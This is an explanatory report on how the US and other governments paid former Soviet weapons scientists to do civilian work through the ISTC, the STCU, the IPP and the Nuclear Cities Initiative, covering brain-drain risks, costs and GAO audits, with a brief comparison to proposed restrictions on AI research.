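# Redirecting weapons scientists to civilian work, and whether AI has an equivalent

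## What did governments fear after the Soviet collapse, and how did they respond?

When the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, it left behind the people who had built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD) and the missiles that deliver them. By the mid-1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and a few other governments were paying thousands of those people to do civilian research. This policy, usually called redirection, gives weapons experts paid civilian work so that they neither sell their knowledge nor return to weapons work. Its purpose was to prevent a "brain drain", which here means the passage of weapons expertise to states or groups seeking such weapons, whether the expert emigrates, travels, teaches or helps from a distance.

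Redirecting scientists was a small part of a larger American effort, and at first the weapons caused more alarm than the people who made them. In December 1991 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, told a House committee that Moscow still had effective control of about 27,000 nuclear weapons, but that the central government was "evaporating before our eyes" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Four of the new states, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, had long-range nuclear weapons on their soil. The Soviet weapons program also left behind hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium, and a workforce that the state had kept in comfort and isolation but could no longer pay.

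### The money runs out

The Soviet Union designed and built its nuclear weapons in ten closed cities that appeared on no map. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives their combined population as 705,800. Two of the cities, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the design laboratories, the counterparts of Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Residents depended entirely on subsidies from Moscow and had lived well by Soviet standards.

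The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), written for the US Congress, gives a detailed account of what happened to them. In the late spring of 1993, staff at both laboratories went two months without pay. They held protest rallies in June, and the payments resumed. A Doctor of Sciences, a rank several years of research beyond a PhD, earned less than a railroad conductor. Managers told scientists to grow vegetables to supplement their food, and American visitors to one of the sites reported that its hospitals lacked basic medicines and anesthetics. The scientists also lost standing, since the government no longer seemed to value their skills. Younger staff took it hardest because they had not shared in the comradeship of the early years. The hardship continued into 1995. In a letter that June, included in the National Security Archive's *3429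 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, a Russian parliamentarian warned that nuclear specialists "are driven to desperation".

The chemical and biological weapons institutes also lost a privileged position. *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999), which drew on interviews with scientists and officials in Moscow and Washington, reports that researchers who handled dangerous pathogens had once earned about double the ordinary Soviet wage. After 1991, two of the Moscow biological institutes received 5 percent of their former funding. The main chemical weapons institute cut its Moscow staff from 3,500 in 1990 to 1,500 in 1999, and the microbiology center at Obolensk went from 3,000 to 1,200. Soviet institutes were overstaffed by Western standards, so some of this shrinkage would have been healthy in other circumstances, but it left people with sensitive skills out of work.

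Meanwhile, the borders had stopped working as a barrier. The Soviet Union had never had a Western-style customs service, because the state monopolized foreign trade and intrusive border police dealt with the rest. Both controls weakened together, and corruption spread among border staff. Russia created a commission to license sensitive exports in April 1992, but the Office of Technology Assessment found the systems in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan far more rudimentary. People could also leave more easily after a liberal exit law, which the Soviet parliament had passed in May 1991, took effect in Russia at the start of 1993. On paper, the authorities could still keep the most dangerous experts in the country, because the law let them bar holders of state secrets from leaving for five years after their last contact with secret material, and longer in individual cases.

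### How many people knew enough to matter?

Governments had only rough estimates of the number of weapons scientists. Gates gave the Senate one set of figures in January 1992, which the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* reproduces. SIPRI quotes a similar CIA estimate and a more careful breakdown by Robert Gallucci, then an assistant secretary of state. The British government gave Parliament its own figures that November (Hansard, 1992). Almost a decade later, officials of the centers that paid the scientists still gave only a range, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

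Most figures for biological weapons trace back to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian enterprise that hid much of the Soviet program. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker used them in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a 2002 thesis by the Ukrainian diplomat Shalkovskyi, adds a figure for chemical weapons.

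| Estimate | Whom it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, in Heritage Foundation | People involved in producing nuclear weapons | Nearly 1,000,000 |
| | People able to design them | 1,000–2,000 |
| CIA, in SIPRI | People cleared to work with nuclear weapons | 900,000 |
| | People with detailed knowledge of weapon design | 2,000 |
| | People with high-level skill in producing fissile material | 3,000–5,000 |
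| Gallucci, in SIPRI | People able to direct a whole weapons program | 100–200 |
| | People directly involved in making the weapons | "some thousands" |
| | All nuclear staff, including support | Close to 100,000 |
| British government, in Hansard | People with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production | 10,000–15,000 |
| | People with access to the most sensitive information | 2,000–3,000 |
| Science center officials, in GAO | Senior scientists in all the WMD institutes | 30,000–75,000 |
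| Alibek, in Issues in Science and Technology | All staff in biological weapons work | About 70,000 |
| Shalkovskyi | All staff in chemical weapons work | About 30,000 |

The estimates range from one hundred to one million, mostly because they define the group differently. The CIA and the British had similar estimates of how many people could design a nuclear weapon. It remained unclear which kind of expert a buyer would want. A state starting from nothing would want one of Gallucci's hundred or two hundred, while a state stuck on a particular component might get more from somebody who had spent twenty years on shaped explosives and knew little else. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, argued that skilled technicians, retirees and even key administrators could also pass on sensitive information.

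Officials also disagreed about which specialty was the most dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment worried most about nuclear and missile specialists, who had few civilian jobs to turn to, and thought chemists and biologists were more employable. In 1992, Gates singled out the makers of biological weapons because he thought their skills had no civilian counterpart. Even an agreed definition would have been hard to apply to individuals. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discussed Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist whom news reports that year linked to Iran's nuclear program. It observed that outsiders have trouble establishing whether someone is a weapons expert, and even more trouble establishing whether that person is inclined to sell that expertise.

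### Routes out, and the cases on record

Governments first feared that bomb and missile designers would emigrate to work in Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Over the following decade, analysts identified less visible ways for expertise to spread. A scientist could go abroad on a short visit or a one-year contract. Foreign agents could recruit scientists inside Russia, often under cover of an ordinary business deal. Tucker described "moonlighting by modem", in which a scientist with a legitimate job advises a foreign weapons project by e-mail or fax, and he thought that some might be selling documents, including detailed production recipes. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, saw a shift toward "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned weapons-related skills at institutions in the former Soviet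 Union. A salary that keeps an expert in Moscow prevents emigration but does much less to prevent these other transfers.

The best-established cases are attempts that failed or that the authorities stopped. In December 1992 Russian officers arrested more than fifty rocket scientists at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, just as they were about to leave for highly paid jobs in North Korea. They came from the Makeyev Design Bureau, a leading missile designer. All of them held the necessary visas, which suggests that the legal bar on exit was weak. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the affair might have been a sting.

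Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk center, wrote in a 1995 memoir that he had been desperate for work and had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, in May 1993. Neither replied. In one clear case of official action to stop expertise from spreading through teaching, the Russian government shut a training program for Iranian students at Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg in July 1998, citing national security.

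Most reports of knowledge actually getting out also concern Iran. The *New York Times* reported in December 1998 that Iranian representatives had offered biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when many earned about $100. Most refused, but scientists told the paper that at least five colleagues had gone. A US official told Smithson that staff of a Moscow epidemiology institute had spent a year working in Iran in 1994, and Russian biologists recalled acquaintances who had left to teach or do AIDS research there. The biologists thought these acquaintances had not realized they were being recruited for weapons work. A Moscow newspaper alleged that the head of a plant-disease institute led a delegation to Tehran in 1998 and handed over information on destroying crops.

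There is less evidence about other countries. A Russian defense official confirmed in 1993 that over 1,000 scientists and technicians had traveled to China on exchanges and that 300 had settled there. Outsiders could not tell how many of them knew anything about warheads or missiles. A case involving Syria concerned a sale of goods, though the seller was also an expert. In April 1994, President Yeltsin dismissed General Anatolii Kuntsevich, who headed the committee for dismantling chemical and biological weapons, after it emerged that he had agreed to sell equipment and chemical ingredients to a Syrian laboratory.

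The evidence is thinner than the number of retellings suggests. Tucker and Smithson wrote in the same year, and both rely on the same *New York Times* article. Smithson checked it with American officials and the director of a biological institute, who told her it was accurate. Several of the other claims about Iran come from an opposition group with a strong motive to make them. Russian officials are no more reliable as sources. In March 1993 Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, said that the laboratory had lost no workers despite many foreign "proposals". By June, when his staff were protesting over pay, he was saying that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. He gave no confirmation, and the change could plausibly have been an appeal for Western money.

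Overall assessments nonetheless found that little expertise had leaked. In mid-1994 the Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that hardship had driven anyone out of the former Soviet Union to do weapons research. Tucker wrote in 1999 that the predicted mass exodus had not happened, partly because few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien country, even for more money. Shalkovskyi concluded that chemical and biological expertise did leak to Iran and Syria in the 1990s, but "to a very limited degree". The RAND group also thought there were few actual cases, and argued that a supply-and-demand model of poor scientists and rich buyers left out the many barriers between them. All of this evidence is much better on emigration than on quieter routes, because colleagues would notice if a scientist left Arzamas but not if he sent an e-mail. Even the evidence on emigration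 has gaps. About three hundred former Biopreparat scientists moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and no one could say how many ended up in countries of concern.

### The Nunn-Lugar program

Congress acted before any of this was known, and before the Soviet Union had formally ended. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attached an amendment to a bill on an arms control treaty. In November Congress approved a $500 million package. According to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998), $400 million was to help transport, store, safeguard and destroy nuclear and other weapons, and $100 million was to move humanitarian aid. The Senate vote was 86 to 8, according to the Cato Institute, later a harsh critic of the program. The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991 became law on December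 12. The effort was first called the Nunn-Lugar program and later Cooperative Threat Reduction.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* lists the law's purposes: to destroy weapons; to transport, store, disable and safeguard them in the meantime; and to establish verifiable safeguards against their spread. The list does not mention scientists, although Nunn had warned in the debate about the spread of "scientific know-how" as well as weapons and materials.

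Congress let the president transfer up to $400 million from existing defense accounts but provided no new money. It asked that the work rely on American technology and technicians where feasible. The following year, it raised the ceiling to $800 million over two years and allowed no more than $25 million of the new authority to be used for joint research programs.

The United States struggled to spend the money. In July 1992 the GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* found that money was not the constraint, since most of the first $400 million had not been assigned to specific projects. By March 1994 Congress had authorized $1.2 billion, but the government had committed only $117 million. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed slow negotiations with the new republics and slow approvals in Washington. The delay led many Russian scientists and politicians to believe that the program existed to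 help American industry and disarm the Russian military. Belugin said that US policy was to "destroy us as soon as possible", which upset American laboratory scientists who had thought of him as a partner.

The program's most visible work was on the weapons. The smaller, tactical ones had gone back to Russia by mid-1992, but strategic weapons remained in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1990 Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, and Kazakhstan had 104 missiles carrying 1,040. Both also had weapons for bombers. By Smithson's figures, Kazakhstan gave up 1,410 warheads in 1995, and Ukraine gave up 1,825 and Belarus 81 in 1996. The total of 3,316 is close to the 3,429 that the National Security Archive counts outside Russia at the end of 1991. Much of this was achieved through diplomacy, and American money made it practicable. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative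 Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) describes the missile base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where the program destroyed both the missiles and their silos. In Russia, work on retiring old missiles and securing warheads went on for two decades and was largely complete when the governing agreement expired in 2013.

Securing nuclear material took longer. SIPRI estimated that the Soviet Union had produced 700 to 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and some 170 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. About 15 kilograms of the uranium or 4 kilograms of the plutonium is enough for a bomb. Soviet managers had protected the material by controlling who could enter a building, but they had never kept accurate inventories, so a theft by an insider might have gone unnoticed. By March 1994 the Pentagon had proposed $75 million for better safeguards and export controls but had committed less than $1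 million. The Energy Department later helped Russia with guards, locks and record-keeping at its storage sites. The program also helped build a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy chemical weapons, of which Russia had declared 40,000 tonnes.

Very little of the money was meant for weapons scientists. In fiscal year 1992 the United States gave $25 million to the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, the main channel for paying them, while the Nunn-Lugar budget was $400 million. By early 2001 Congress had appropriated $227 million for that center and its counterpart in Kyiv, and two Energy Department programs with similar aims had committed about $126 million, for a total of about $353 million. Another GAO report of the same year, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, put the total that Congress had authorized for all threat reduction work in the former Soviet Union at more than $5.5 billion.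 The scientists' share was still around 6 percent, though the figure is rough because agencies count money at different stages.

Price explains part of that, because cutting up missiles and building chemical plants is expensive and Russian scientists' salaries were low. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1994 that a scientist could live on $300 to $400 a month. At the upper figure, a year's pay would have cost less than $10 million for the 2,000 weapon designers the CIA estimated, but $360 million for 75,000 senior scientists, which was nearly the whole annual Nunn-Lugar budget. Whether 6 percent was enough therefore depends on which estimate of the workforce is right.

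Some proposals for international agreements to restrict AI research now cite redirection as a precedent, arguing that governments that banned certain lines of work could pay the researchers to do something else. The Soviet danger lay in warheads and fissile material, which were bulky and hard to make, and in the skills of people whom a salary might keep at home. In AI, much of the capability lies in model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the people who trained it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Training and running models also takes computing capacity, or compute. The chips that supply it are physical objects, so in that respect they are more like plutonium than knowledge. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which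 has no equivalent in the Soviet weapons complex.

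## How did the programs move weapons scientists into civilian work?

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow and its counterpart in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), worked much like ordinary research funders. Scientists proposed a civilian project, foreign governments decided whether to pay for it, and the center checked that the work took place. But the centers wanted applicants who knew how to build weapons of mass destruction. Two US Energy Department programs focused more on commercial jobs.

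### Founding the ISTC

Germany first proposed an international program in 1991, according to *Introduction and Background* (1996), part of the US National Research Council's early assessment of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Germany, Russia and the United States jointly proposed the ISTC in February 1992. The European Community soon took Germany's place, and Japan joined too. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories had already begun exchange visits with their Russian counterparts, using contacts from a joint nuclear test-monitoring experiment in 1988, but they could not offer much money.

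The parties signed the agreement on November 27, 1992, but the center didn't open until fifteen months later. Alessi and Lehman trace the delay to the summer of 1992, when officials stopped to translate the text into every official language of the European Community. By the time they finished, President Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict. As many as five parliamentary committees debated the agreement. Opponents argued that diplomatic immunity would let the center's foreign staff spy with impunity, and that its audit rights would let foreigners into secret sites. After Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in 1993, the four parties agreed to apply the agreement provisionally. Russia never moved beyond provisional application, so the 2010 withdrawal decree, reproduced in the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, had to end that too.

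During the delay, the center's first staff wrote procedures and prepared proposals in offices lent by Russia's atomic energy ministry. As a result, the governing board could approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting, in March 1994.

### One project, from proposal to audit

Arzamas-16, the design laboratory now known as Sarov, was one of the largest recipients of ISTC grants. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) describes a team there developing a way to detect leaks from gas pipelines. The researchers used a deuterium-fluoride laser and compared how strongly the air absorbed its light at two wavelengths. They were working with Los Alamos and hoped to sell the method to Gazprom, the Russian gas company.

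Such a team had to follow the rules in the 1992 *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* and the 1994 *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center*, both of which the National Research Council reprinted in 1996.

The statute required each proposal to describe the work, its location, its participants and any commercial results the team expected, and to include an itemized budget. Alessi and Lehman add that the proposal named the scientists and gave their specialties and experience. The center had to avoid soliciting secret or weapons-related information, so applicants had to show that they were weapons experts without revealing their weapons knowledge.

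Every project needed written consent from the government of the country where the work would take place, including a promise to admit auditors. The host government also certified that the listed scientists had weapons expertise, and the GAO found that the US State Department had no independent way to check. The consent rule gave Russia control over which institutes took part. As of 2001, four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defense ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the program could not reach their scientists.

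The center had five days to send a proposal abroad for review by scientific advisers from each party. The advisers had thirty days to reply, and the proposal was supposed to reach the board by day 45. The parties acknowledged in their own review after two years that the advisers could not keep up with this schedule.

Each funding government also selected projects itself. The United States received about 1,000 proposals a year from the two centers. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments first looked for conflicts with US policy, such as an institute working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Specialists from the national laboratories and elsewhere then judged the science and checked how many of the team were weapons scientists. In 1996 the United States required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons experience. By 2001 its reviewers recommended rejecting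 any team in which fewer than half were senior weapons scientists, although the United States would sometimes share the cost of such a project with another funder.

A separate group screened every proposal for military uses. It rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Biology proposals were harder to judge, since offensive and defensive research are almost indistinguishable until the last stages of making a weapon. The group also considered whether a grant might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research. This is a serious objection to redirection in general, because funding a weapons team's civilian work also keeps the team together.

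Many acceptable proposals still failed for lack of money. Before the March 2001 board meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals to the Moscow center, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31. It favored those with the most senior scientists, the best science, or an institute it was particularly worried about. A scientifically weak project could be funded because of concern about its institute.

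The board approved projects by consensus among the funders. Russia and the other recipient states did not vote on which projects to fund, because they had already given or refused consent. Each funder chose which projects to support, alone or with others, rather than paying into a common pool, but any funder could block a project that another was willing to pay for.

The center's staff then worked out a contract with the team. It barred any profit and limited the institute's overhead to 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel. The institute normally kept the patents, while the funder received a free and exclusive license to use them commercially in its own territory. The inventors were entitled to at least 15 percent of any royalties. If the institute broke the terms, the center could end the project and demand the money and equipment back.

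The center paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, and the founding agreement exempted the money from Russian income tax. In 2001 a senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centers counted 220 days as a full working year, so a scientist could normally earn at most about $4,800 a year.

Institutes often owed their staff months of salary and usually spent outside money on the arrears. Paying individuals instead of institutes avoided this. A director could still reduce a grant holder's ordinary salary to even out pay among the staff, so some of the benefit probably reached colleagues outside the project.

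**Monitoring.** The institute sent the center financial and technical reports every quarter, and the center paid only after checking the accounts. At least once during a project, the center's specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at prototypes and experimental results. Most of these inspectors were Russian or Ukrainian, and the State Department said most were former weapons scientists. The Pentagon's contract auditors also examined a sample of American-funded projects. They carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, 44 of them with a technical expert.

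These powers had limits. Institutes received at least 20 days' notice of a visit and could close off any part of the site that the project did not use. At Arzamas-16, some equipment was in classified areas, and some staff suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets. Auditors also had no right to ask what a scientist did on days the center did not pay for.

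### Why the founders chose this design

The United States could have run its own program, but Alessi and Lehman argue that making the ISTC international protected it from the suspicion Russians felt toward other American aid. Russia had a seat on the board, supplied the building and could refuse any project on its soil. They report that the center kept working when other American programs stalled, for instance during Yeltsin's illnesses. Alessi was the first American on the board and Lehman was its chairman when they wrote, so they had reason to think well of the center. Lev Ryabev, the Russian board member, similarly said in the ISTC's *Annual Report 2014* that the board could not act against Russia's interests without Russia's consent.

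The tax exemption is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the center. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), one of the two Energy Department programs, had no agreement with the governments concerned, so it had to send its payments through the ISTC, the STCU and an American foundation to avoid foreign taxes. The disadvantage of the international form was that Russia could exclude some institutes entirely and could leave the ISTC on six months' notice, as it eventually did.

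The centers also offered part-time grants instead of jobs. In the mid-1990s, the average ISTC grant covered about half of a researcher's time. At Arzamas-16, some 50 projects supported about 1,200 people part-time while the laboratory continued to employ them. The National Research Council approved of this arrangement, reasoning that even part-time support encouraged openness and contact with foreign scientists. Part-time grants also spread the money more widely, and the center did not have to create civilian employers in a collapsing economy.

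By 2000 many scientists were working much less than half time on the projects. The GAO counted 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects at the two centers that year:

| Days worked on the projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% |
| 200 or more | 207 | 3% |

Someone who worked 50 days at $22 a day earned $1,100 from the program. The contract did not stop that person from doing weapons research for the institute on other days. ISTC officials replied that they wanted to give scientists other work so that they would be less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, and had never set out to stop Russians from working on Russia's own weapons. That position is consistent, but a scientist with most of the year free also had time to advise a foreign client by e-mail.

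The third choice was to mix weapons scientists with others. Alessi and Lehman say that the center welcomed civilian scientists because they could help weapons experts work outside their specialties. By March 1996, more than 100 projects involved more than one institute. Soviet secrecy had often kept researchers from knowing much about the work of neighboring laboratories, and the National Research Council considered these new collaborations among the center's most important contributions. The Council also believed that a scientist with Western colleagues would be less likely to accept an offer from a hostile government, but it found Western participation weak. Grants could not pay for foreign collaborators to travel, and many of them seem to have made about one short visit a year.

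Mixed teams made the program less precisely targeted at weapons scientists. Even under the 60 percent rule, up to two in five people on an American-funded project might have had no weapons knowledge to sell. Weapons fields were also unevenly represented. Of the experts on ISTC projects in 1995, 63 percent had a background in nuclear weapons and 16 percent in missiles, but only 4 percent in biological weapons and 3 percent in chemical weapons.

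### What it cost per scientist

From 1994 to mid-1998, the ISTC funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, which involved 21,000 scientists and engineers. That averages about $295,000 a project and $8,300 a person. The per-person figure covers all project costs, including equipment, travel and overhead, over an average project length of two and a half years.

The ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* shows that the center had paid scientists $541.0 million, or 62 percent of the $868.0 million that funders had allocated to projects since 1994. If the share was similar in the early years, the average participant received about $5,200. That was enough to live on for a little more than a year, by the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of living costs, but it was spread over several years. Pay was also low in 2010. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, a profile by a nonprofit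 that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the center paid $25.5 million to over 11,000 scientists that year, or about $2,300 each.

The cost per person depends heavily on who is counted. The GAO also counted about 21,000 people, but only senior weapons scientists, at both centers, through 2000. By March 2001 funders had put $328.5 million into projects at the two centers, or about $15,600 for each senior scientist, nearly twice the earlier figure. This is arguably the better measure for a program meant to reach people with dangerous knowledge, since it treats the junior staff and technicians as part of the cost.

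The ISTC's own headcounts also differ. A statement by its board (ISTC, 2009) gave about 90,000 scientists and engineers, but the annual report for 2012 gives 75,180. The National Academies put the total at about 74,000, at more than 900 institutions. Some of the difference may come from counting people twice when they worked on more than one project. The money allocated works out to about $8,900 per person on the 2009 figures and $11,500 on the 2012 figures.

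By the end of 2014, the last year of projects in Russia, the ISTC had supported 2,807 projects worth $881.3 million. About 60,000 people at 600 Russian institutions had taken part. The European Union contributed $244.8 million, the United States $227.3 million, Japan $65.0 million and Canada $35.3 million. The largest amount, $284.2 million, came from "partners", which were agencies and companies that paid for research they wanted.

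The center started the partner program hoping that industry would gradually replace government subsidies, but this had not happened by 2012. American government agencies had by then provided $208.3 million of the partner money, while companies and other nongovernmental partners had provided $23.9 million, less than 3 percent of all project funding. Counting both the agencies' spending and the regular American contribution, the US government had paid for about half of everything the ISTC funded.

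### The center in Kyiv

Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow, so it founded its own, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), with Canada, Sweden and the United States. The four countries signed the agreement on October 25, 1993, and the STCU began funding projects in 1995. The text, which appears in the National Research Council's *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996), closely follows the Moscow center's agreement, with the same terms on host consent, tax exemption, audit rights and six months' notice for leaving. It adds cleanup after nuclear reactor accidents to the center's aims, a concern for Ukraine after Chernobyl. It also lets the director consult outside experts directly, without a standing scientific committee.

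The STCU was much smaller than the ISTC and depended more on US funding. By March 2001 it had received $45.3 million for projects, compared with $283.2 million for the ISTC. The United States had supplied about 72 percent of the STCU's money and 45 percent of the ISTC's.

### Looking for private employers

The Energy Department started the IPP in 1994. In the short term it supplemented scientists' salaries, as the centers did, but its long-term aim was to create private jobs that would last without American money. The GAO described the system in a December 2007 report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

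Each project brought together an institute in the former Soviet Union, an American national laboratory and an American company. The laboratory usually submitted the proposal and supervised the work. The company shared the cost of developing a technology it hoped to sell, and the department would not approve a project without a company partner. Companies had to join an industry coalition, which reviewed proposals for commercial potential and asked for at least the outline of a business plan. At least 65 percent of a project's funding had to go abroad, to the scientists or their institutes for supplies and overhead.

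Congress later set stricter rules for the IPP than the centers had for their own grants. For funds available after fiscal year 1999, it barred the department from paying anyone who was still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. It also barred payments to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, which, as written, ruled out the mixed teams that the ISTC welcomed.

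The department judged the program by how many scientists it supported and how many lasting private jobs it created. It took the job numbers from an annual survey of the companies. By April 2007 it was reporting that the program had supported 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 jobs, but the GAO disputed these figures.

### Jobs for whole cities

The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began with an agreement between the United States and Russia in September 1998, focused on Russia's ten closed nuclear cities, where about 122,000 people worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russia wanted to shrink its weapons complex, and its officials said the cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years. The United States offered to help find investors, train displaced workers to write business plans, and share its experience of downsizing its own complex.

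The program could work only in the municipal parts of the cities, outside the secret institutes. It started with Sarov, Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) and Zheleznogorsk. According to the GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Energy Department officials expected the restricted areas to shrink as businesses grew around them. They also thought weapons scientists would be less likely to leave a city where their relatives and friends had work. One project helped turn former weapons assembly buildings in Sarov into commercial space. Others provided bank loans for small businesses, or medical equipment and school exchanges meant to make the cities more attractive to investors.

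Unlike the centers, the initiative did not pay scientists directly. In its first two years it funded 26 projects, which employed about 370 people, roughly 1 percent of even the lower Russian estimate of the jobs needed. It also overlapped with the IPP, which was working in some of the same cities. The initiative ended in September 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired. Italy's foreign ministry backed a smaller European version that would have avoided the problem of founding businesses by having older weapons scientists develop environmental and energy-saving technology for European companies.

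The table compares the four programs. They measured success by counting people, projects and jobs, which are much easier to record than offers from abroad that scientists turned down.

| Program | Aim | Who paid | Payment route | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC | Give weapons scientists civilian research, mainly in Russia | The United States, the European Union, Japan and others; Russia supplied the building and local staff | From the center to personal bank accounts, tax free | Weapons scientists employed and projects funded |
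| STCU | The same, mainly in Ukraine | Mostly the United States, with the European Union, Canada and others; Ukraine supplied the building | From the center to personal bank accounts, tax free | Weapons scientists employed and projects funded |
| IPP | Supplement salaries, then create lasting private jobs | The US Energy Department, with American companies sharing costs | Through the ISTC, the STCU or an American foundation to personal bank accounts | Scientists supported and private jobs created |
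| Nuclear Cities Initiative | Create civilian jobs in closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex | The US Energy Department, which hoped to attract private investors | Contracts with Russian organizations, business loans and community projects | Jobs created and reductions in the weapons complex, with no numerical targets as of 2001 |

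## Did the programs reduce the risk that weapons knowledge would spread?

A count of scientists on a payroll shows at most that money reached them. They may have kept designing weapons, and they may have been as willing as before to sell what they knew. A grant could also make a bomb designer less interested in a job in Tehran while he stayed in his old weapons job, which is close to what ISTC officials said they wanted.

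In 1996, two years after the ISTC's first grants, the National Research Council gave the center a favorable review. The council valued the contacts that the grants created between laboratories, and it expected scientists with Western colleagues to be less open to offers from hostile governments. That prediction was reasonable, but nobody had yet tested it. Later audits dealt mostly with money and personnel and were much harsher.

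### How much money left the United States?

The GAO published four audits of these programs between 1999 and 2007. Three of them share the main title *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

| Year and program | What the auditors examined | The agency's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, IPP | 79 projects and 15 Russian defense institutes | The Energy Department fully accepted 10 of 11 recommendations |
| 2001, Nuclear Cities Initiative | All 26 projects, with a visit to Sarov | The Energy Department accepted the recommendations |
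| 2001, science centers | 35 American-funded projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine | The State Department agreed with the main findings |
| 2007, IPP | 207 of 929 projects, with usable pay records for 97, and interviews at 22 institutes | The Energy Department agreed with 8 of 11 recommendations and rejected 2 |

In its 1999 audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the GAO traced the $63.5 million the IPP spent from 1994 to June 1998. About 63 percent, or $39.8 million, stayed in the United States, mostly at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which managed the projects. The other $23.7 million went to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The institutes deducted overhead, taxes and fees before paying anyone, so the auditors could not establish how much the scientists received.

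Joseph Biden, then a senator, defended the program that year in the Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*. He conceded that scientists in Russia had received, on average, less than half of what the program sent there. If the same was true in the other countries, less than 19 cents of each dollar reached a scientist. Biden pointed out that American laboratory staff earned far more than the Russians they supervised, and that the tighter management the GAO wanted would take more of the American staff's time. That explains some of the imbalance. But the ISTC, which relied on Russian staff and paid people directly, passed about 62 percent of its project money on to scientists. That figure leaves out the center's running costs, but these were modest. According to the GAO, the two centers together expected to spend about $6.3 million on operations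 in 2001.

After the 1999 audit, Congress limited the national laboratories to 35 percent of the IPP's money. But in April 2000 the GAO reported that the IPP was still paying Russian payroll and income taxes indirectly, and that the ISTC, despite its tax exemptions, had paid value-added tax on equipment bought in Russia.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative also spent most of its money in the United States. According to the 2001 audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, $11.2 million of the $15.9 million it had spent by December 2000, or 70 percent, had stayed there. Energy Department officials called this spending startup costs and expected it to fall as private investors arrived. Officials at Russia's atomic energy ministry told the auditors that if the department was serious about creating jobs, it had to spend more of the money in Russia. The department then set a target of spending at least 51 percent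 there in fiscal year 2001.

The initiative's spending works out to about $43,000 for each of the roughly 370 people its projects employed, most of them part-time. About half of the projects, such as the school exchanges, were not designed to create jobs. None of the industry officials the GAO interviewed said that the improvements from such projects would make them more likely to invest. The department had approved many projects without carefully examining their commercial prospects, because it wanted to start quickly.

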